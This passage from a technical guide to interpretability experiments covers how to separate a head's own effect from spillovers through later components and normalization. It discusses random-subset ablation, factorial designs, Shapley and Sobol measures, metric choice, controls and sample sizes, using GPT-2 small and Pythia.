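The measured drop of 0.20 therefore combines a loss of 0.50 with two spillovers that together add back 0.30. In the third row, the normalization factors inside the model may change too, but these changes have no effect because the later components' outputs are frozen.

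Only the last row needs a new forward pass. For the other two, the experimenter subtracts the head's output from the stored final residual stream and applies the old or new normalization factor. Testing all 144 heads of GPT-2 small takes 145 passes per prompt, as many as an ordinary ablation study.

The split depends on the order of the steps. To count the later components' response first, a researcher can divide the final stream of the ablated run by the *original* factor. If this gives 11.71, the later components account for 0.21 and the rescaling for 0.09. Both splits come from the same runs, so a researcher can report both.

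A second pass per head, with every normalization factor frozen, separates two reasons why later components respond. If the logit is 11.68 in this pass, 0.18 of their 0.21 response is due to the missing output and 0.03 to rescaled inputs. A third pass can freeze the attention patterns. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) calls this pattern-preserving ablation and reports results similar to those of ordinary ablation. With all three passes per head, GPT-2 small needs 433 passes per prompt.

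The direct effect alone is a poor way to search for important components. Kramár and colleagues point out that nothing at an earlier token position has a direct effect on the final prediction. They also found neurons in Pythia-12B whose direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effect, because later components canceled most of it. AtP can miss such neurons, since a small error in estimating either of two canceling effects can make the total look close to zero. Their remedy, GradDrop, runs one backward pass per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. Blocking the gradient is equivalent to freezing the layer's output, so each pass approximates a component's effect without that layer's response. This takes little compute because each pass covers every component at once.

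### Ablating random subsets

Economists detect displacement by varying the share of people treated in each area. The equivalent for a transformer is to ablate each component independently with probability $p$, run the model, and repeat with new random subsets. Kramár and colleagues estimate the effect of component $n$ as

$$\hat I(n) = \text{average effect of subsets with } n \;-\; \text{average effect of subsets without } n .$$

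Each run provides information about every component. If components don't interact, the estimate is correct on average. If they interact only in pairs, it has a bias:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat I(n)\big] = I(n) + p \sum_{n' \neq n} \sigma_{nn'} .$$

Here $I(n)$ is the effect of ablating $n$ alone, and $\sigma_{nn'}$ is the effect of ablating $n$ and $n'$ together minus the sum of their separate effects. The bias arises because a share $p$ of the other components is also ablated whenever $n$ is.

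The bias is a reason to keep $p$ small when measuring a single effect, but it is useful for studying spillovers. Plotting the estimate at several values of $p$ gives a line that starts at the single-ablation effect and has a slope equal to the component's total interaction with all the others. A curve indicates interactions among three or more components.

In the earlier example, two heads each have no effect when ablated alone but cause a drop of 2 when ablated together. The estimated effect of either head is 0.2 when the other is ablated 10 percent of the time, 1.0 at 50 percent and 1.8 at 90 percent. Single ablation corresponds to a rate of zero, so it gives an estimate of zero for both heads.

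The method is noisy because the other ablations also change the output. If the output has standard deviation $s$ across runs, the standard error after $m$ runs is about $s/\sqrt{m\,p(1-p)}$. With $s = 1$ logit and 1,000 runs, that is 0.06 at a rate of 50 percent and 0.11 at 10 percent, too large to detect a typical head's effect. Kramár and colleagues found that AtP located important components with less computation. They recommend subset sampling for large components studied over many prompts, and as a check on AtP\*. To run the check, the experimenter samples subsets of the components that AtP\* ranked low and calculates an upper bound on the largest effect AtP\* could have missed.

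A report has to state what fraction of units the experiment changed, because different fractions can support different conclusions. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) tested whether a small image classifier behaved the same after half of the units in one hidden layer were pruned. The test swapped the values of random units between images in both the original and pruned networks. For the best pruning method, the two networks agreed on about 99 percent of tests when 10 percent of units were swapped, but on 69 percent when half were.

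### Groups and factorial designs

Airbnb's experimenters gave whole clusters of competing listings the same treatment. An interpretability researcher can similarly ablate all the heads that share a function. Backup heads in the group then can't compensate, so the result is closer to the effect of losing that function. The result doesn't show how to divide the loss among the heads.

It is hard to find a good control for ablating a large group of heads. In Pythia-2.8B, *The Communication Map of a Transformer* identified a community of 443 heads, out of 1,024, that supports the continuation of repeated text. Ablating it destroyed 97.1 percent of the model's improvement on the second copy. A random set with the same number of heads per layer destroyed 90.5 percent, but it had to share 222 heads with the community because too few others were left in those layers. A random set of the same size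 drawn only from heads outside the community destroyed 2.9 percent, though those heads are in different layers. In GPT-Neo, the two kinds of random set destroyed 97.1 and 63.5 percent, respectively, so damage from a large ablation there is weak evidence of what the ablated heads do.

A factorial design tests every combination of present and absent components. The cost doubles with each one:

| Heads | All combinations | Singles and pairs only |
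|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 11 (Name Movers and backups) | 2,048 | 67 |
| 26 (the whole circuit) | 67 million | 352 |
| 144 (all of GPT-2 small) | about $2 \times 10^{43}$ | 10,441 |

These counts are runs per prompt. A full design is practical for a small group of heads that a researcher already suspects of interacting. Testing only pairs misses any interaction among three or more heads.

An experiment can also set a component's output to values other than fully present or absent. Kadu and colleagues show that when one number summarizes each component's output, a grid with four values per component determines every interaction in a cubic formula. This grid takes 16 runs for two components and 1,024 for five. The transport contrast is the smallest design of this kind, with two values for each of two heads.

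### Shapley values

A Shapley value divides a joint effect into shares that add up exactly. For $m$ components, let $f(A)$ be the drop in output from ablating the set $A$. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) writes it as an average over every order in which the components could be removed:

$$\phi_k = \text{average over orderings of } \big( f(B + k) - f(B) \big),$$

where $B$ is the set of components that come before $k$ in an ordering, and $B + k$ is that set with $k$ added. The experimenter removes the components one after another, records how much each removal adds to the damage, and repeats this for the other orderings. Two heads that can fully replace each other and jointly contribute 2 get 1 each.

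The meaning of the shares depends on $f$. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads* applies the formula to a separate classifier that uses measurements of a model's heads to predict whether the model's answer is correct, so the shares show which heads the classifier relies on. Dividing up the language model's own output requires computing $f$ from ablation runs.

Computing exact values requires testing every subset of heads, so researchers usually sample orderings instead. For a single prompt, one ordering of 144 heads takes about 144 runs, and 1,000 orderings take about 144,000. *Mechanist* (2026) advises reporting sampling-based estimates with their approximation error and the computation used.

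Averaging the subset-sampling estimate over all rates from 0 to 1 gives exactly the Shapley value. If components interact only in pairs, a rate of 50 percent alone gives the same value. The main weakness of Shapley values is that this average gives equal weight to every degree of damage, including models that have lost nearly all their heads. A researcher who cares about the intact model may prefer the direct effect.

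### Sobol indices

Sobol indices measure how much of an output's variation depends on one input, including its interactions with the others. Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, adapt them to attention and MLP layers. If $Y$ is the logit difference on a prompt and $Y'$ the logit difference after an intervention on the layer, then

$$ST = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(Y - Y')^2\right]}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)} .$$

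The denominator is the average squared difference between two unrelated prompts. An index of 1 means the intervention changes the output as much as switching to a random prompt would. Guo and colleagues treat an index above 1 as a warning that the intervention may have put the model in an unnatural state.

They calculate the index twice for each layer, once after zeroing its output and once after swapping in its output from a similar prompt. On factual questions in GPT-2 small, swapping the first MLP layer's output gave an index 2.31 times as large as zeroing it did, so wrong information from this layer did more damage than no information. In one example, the swap moved the right answer from first place to 95th. The layer ranked first among the 24 attention and MLP layers by their method, but ninth by zero ablation and eleventh by direct contribution. On the indirect-object task, zeroing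 the same layer's output did more damage than swapping it.

With 500 pairs of prompts, 24 layers and two interventions, one task takes about 24,000 runs. Doing the same for 144 heads would take 144,000.

Because the index squares the change, it doesn't distinguish helpful components from harmful ones, or direct changes from spillovers. Guo and colleagues therefore repeated the swap in the first MLP layer while holding the late layers at their original outputs. This eliminated 82 percent of the squared change, so most of the effect had come through later layers. Their breakdown implies that freezing only the late MLP layers would eliminate 65 percent, and freezing only the late attention layers 25 percent. These add up to more than 82 because the two responses overlap, so here too the share attributed to each depends on which is frozen first.

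### How the metric can create or hide a spillover

The probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one, just as attention weights do. Suppose the only candidates are "Mary", "John" and "the", with logits of 3, 1 and 0. The probability of "Mary" is then 0.84. If an ablation raises the logit of "the" to 3, that probability falls to 0.47, although the logits of both names are unchanged. A researcher who measured only the probability might think the component supported "Mary". The logit difference between the names stays at 2, so measuring only that difference would miss the change in "the".

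The metric can also create an interaction. Suppose a model chooses between only two words, and two heads each add 2 to a logit difference that would otherwise be −1.

| Metric | Neither head | One head | Both heads | Gain from first | Gain from second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | −1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Probability | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| Loss (lower is better) | 1.31 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.26 |
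| Accuracy | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The heads are perfectly additive in the logit difference, but they look redundant by every other measure. A real backup can look the same by those other measures, so a test for interactions should start with the logit difference. However, Kramár and colleagues note that the logit difference depends on which wrong answer the researcher picks, and that choice may be arbitrary if several continuations are plausible. They used the log-probability of the right answer instead, which changes when any competing token's logit rises.

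Accuracy is especially unreliable near 0 or 100 percent. Huang found that GPT-2 small answered none of 200 arithmetic questions correctly, so no ablation could lower its score. It got 99.5 percent right on the copying task, where a head can make the model much less confident without changing any answers. The log-probability of the correct answer can still change in both cases.

In Asiaee's tests on the image classifier, the choice of metric mattered more when more units were swapped. Three measures of agreement gave statistically indistinguishable results when up to 20 percent of units were swapped. At 50 percent, agreement was 0.67 on one measure and 0.58 on another.

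An experiment on spillovers can sensibly report the logit difference as its main result, the log-probability to catch changes in other tokens, and the ratio $S/S'$ to show how much the final normalization could have contributed.

### Controls

Ablating a random set of heads shows how much damage any ablation of that size does. Early layers often matter more than late ones, so the control heads should also come from the same layers as the heads being tested. Four of Huang's top five heads on the copying task were in the first two layers. Controls matched by layer had an average effect of 0.051, more than the 0.029 for fully random heads but still far below the top five's 0.412. Huang built 1,000 controls of each kind without extra runs by resampling existing single-head effects. Such controls can't detect interactions, however, because nobody ablated the five heads together.

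A control task tests whether the effect is specific to the task being studied. Huang's top heads mattered more for copying than for arithmetic, but a random set of heads would show as large a difference about 8 percent of the time. In a larger repetition, that figure rose to 27 percent. The heads have a real effect, but there is no good evidence that it is specific to copying.

For spillovers through normalization, a control should also match the ablation's change in the stream's length. One control leaves the head in place and divides the original final stream by the ablated run's normalization factor. In the earlier example, this raises the logit from 12.00 to 12.09, and it needs no extra forward pass. Another control ablates random heads whose removal changes the factor by the same amount. If ablating them produces the same result as ablating the chosen head, there is no reason to attribute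 that result to what the chosen head writes.

Researchers should also choose components on one set of prompts and measure them on another. Otherwise, some heads will rank near the top partly by chance. Huang used 100 prompts for each step, and the 144 heads ranked almost identically on the two sets, with a correlation of 0.974.

An automatic search for circuits can select different connections even when the mechanism is the same. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran such a search 75 times in five Pythia models, using common words for some searches and rare words for others. The circuits contained different connections, but those found with one kind of word generally worked for the others. The researchers also found that a lenient test, which kept every outgoing connection of each selected component, exaggerated a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage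 points compared with a strict test, which kept only the connections the search had chosen. They reported that the smallest accuracy difference their comparison could reliably detect was 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model. A study that finds no spillover should likewise report the smallest spillover it could reliably detect.

### Removal and recovery

Removing heads can erase an effect just by disrupting the model. Patching heads can produce an effect even when they aren't needed, because other components would have produced it anyway. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (Li, Khargonekar and Shen, 2026) therefore scores both removal and patching on the same set of heads.

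Their prompts each contain 200 symbols, a mixture of B and C, followed by a request for one of two words, neither of which is correct. In Pythia-410M, raising the number of Bs from 50 to 150 changes the logit difference between the words by $\Delta$, which they call the count effect. They zero the chosen heads and measure how much of $\Delta$ disappears. Then they patch in the heads' average outputs from the other count and measure the resulting change, $\Gamma$. The recovery score is $1 - |\Delta - \Gamma|/|\Delta|$, so a patch that produces one and a half times the effect scores 0.5, the same as one that produces half. Penalizing overshoot is useful because a spillover can make the result too large as well as too small.

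| Order of the symbols | Heads chosen | Effect removed | Recovery score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Bs first | 1 | 91% | 0.97 |
| All Cs first | 12 | 66% | 0.76 |
| Alternating | 3 | 92% | 0.91 |
| Random | about 7 | 87% | 0.82 |

Layer-matched random sets removed only 2 to 7 percent of the effect. The search tested each candidate together with the heads it had already chosen, so it accounted for interactions within the set. Scoring heads on both removal and recovery, rather than removal alone, improved recovery by 0.08 to 0.11 in three of the four orders but removed 2 to 5 percentage points less of the effect.

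The heads also matter for ordinary text. Ablating eight heads chosen only on symbolic yes-or-no prompts lowered accuracy on a task about conflicting written reports by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for matched random sets. But the rest of the model was running normally in all of these tests, so high recovery doesn't show that the heads are sufficient on their own.

### How many prompts are enough

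Researchers often check results as they accumulate and stop when the results look clear. An ordinary confidence interval is valid only if researchers fix the number of prompts in advance, because each check gives them another chance to stop on a fluke. Asiaee proposes confidence sequences, which are intervals updated as data arrive that remain valid however often researchers check them.

The test case was denoising whole circuits on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. For a 13-head circuit, a method that adapts to how much the results vary needed 357 prompt pairs to establish that average recovery was at least 95 percent, while a simpler method had not established this after 2,000 pairs.

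These figures use a recovery score cut off at 0 and 1, which can hide a spillover because a patch that makes the answer worse counts as 0 and one that overshoots counts as 1. The mathematics requires a bounded score, but the bounds can be wider. Scores from −1 to 2 would keep most of these cases visible, but the simple method would then require about nine times as many prompts for the same precision, because the number needed grows with the square of the range.

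Testing many heads also requires more data. For a score between 0 and 1, the simplest fixed-size method needs 738 prompts to estimate one head's average effect to within 0.05 at 95 percent confidence, and 1,732 to guarantee this for all 144 heads at once. Comparing two interventions on the same prompts, such as a frozen and an unfrozen ablation of the same head, usually needs fewer because much of the variation between prompts cancels out.

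### A reporting checklist

Kadu and colleagues end their study of patching with six recommendations, which in plainer terms are:

1. Before looking at the results, state which kinds of interaction the analysis considers and how it summarizes each component's output.
2. Save the internal states that the interventions produce, because they determine which explanations the experiment can distinguish.
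3. Use the same range of interventions when comparing two designs.
4. Check a fitted formula against new combinations before trusting its error bars, and don't confuse rejecting a hypothesis with estimating an effect's size.
5. To claim that an effect carries over to another context, run all four combinations, decide in advance what counts as small, and measure numerical noise by repeating the runs in different batches.
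6. Calculate uncertainty in a way that allows for unequal noise and for results that share a replacement prompt.

The third point comes from an easy mistake. Their single patches went beyond the values found on either prompt, but their first set of joint patches did not. As a result, 105 of 185 runs seemed to show an interaction that joint patching would detect less well than single patching. After they matched the ranges, only 9 runs did.

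A study of spillovers should also report the replacement value, what it froze, the change in the normalization factor, and the split in both orders. Asiaee adds that a researcher who scans many components should either correct for doing so or state that the reported intervals are optimistic.

### When one ablation is enough

A plain ablation is enough when the question is how the model behaves without one component on a given kind of prompt. It also works well for screening when components differ greatly in importance. If one head has an effect of 0.4 and most others are below 0.03, a spillover of 0.1 won't change which head to study first.

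Experiments often have to screen components first because there are too many to test exhaustively. Kramár and colleagues calculate that Chinchilla has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position on a 1,024-token prompt. They recommend ranking components with a fast estimate and then patching the top ones individually. Li and colleagues narrowed 384 heads to 192 by direct contribution, then to 48 by single-head interventions, and tested joint interventions only on those 48.

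Such a search can miss a dormant backup at the first step. Finding one requires a second screening with the main heads already ablated, as in conditional co-ablation.

A single ablation is also not enough to divide credit, add up effects, rank heads with similar scores, or predict what happens after another change. It is not enough for a late head on a prompt with a large logit either, because rescaling alone can cancel or reverse the result there. An effect near zero is the most ambiguous result, and the first thing to compare it with is the head's direct effect, which takes no extra run. If the direct effect is large, something compensated for the loss, and the three measurements show whether it was normalization or later components.
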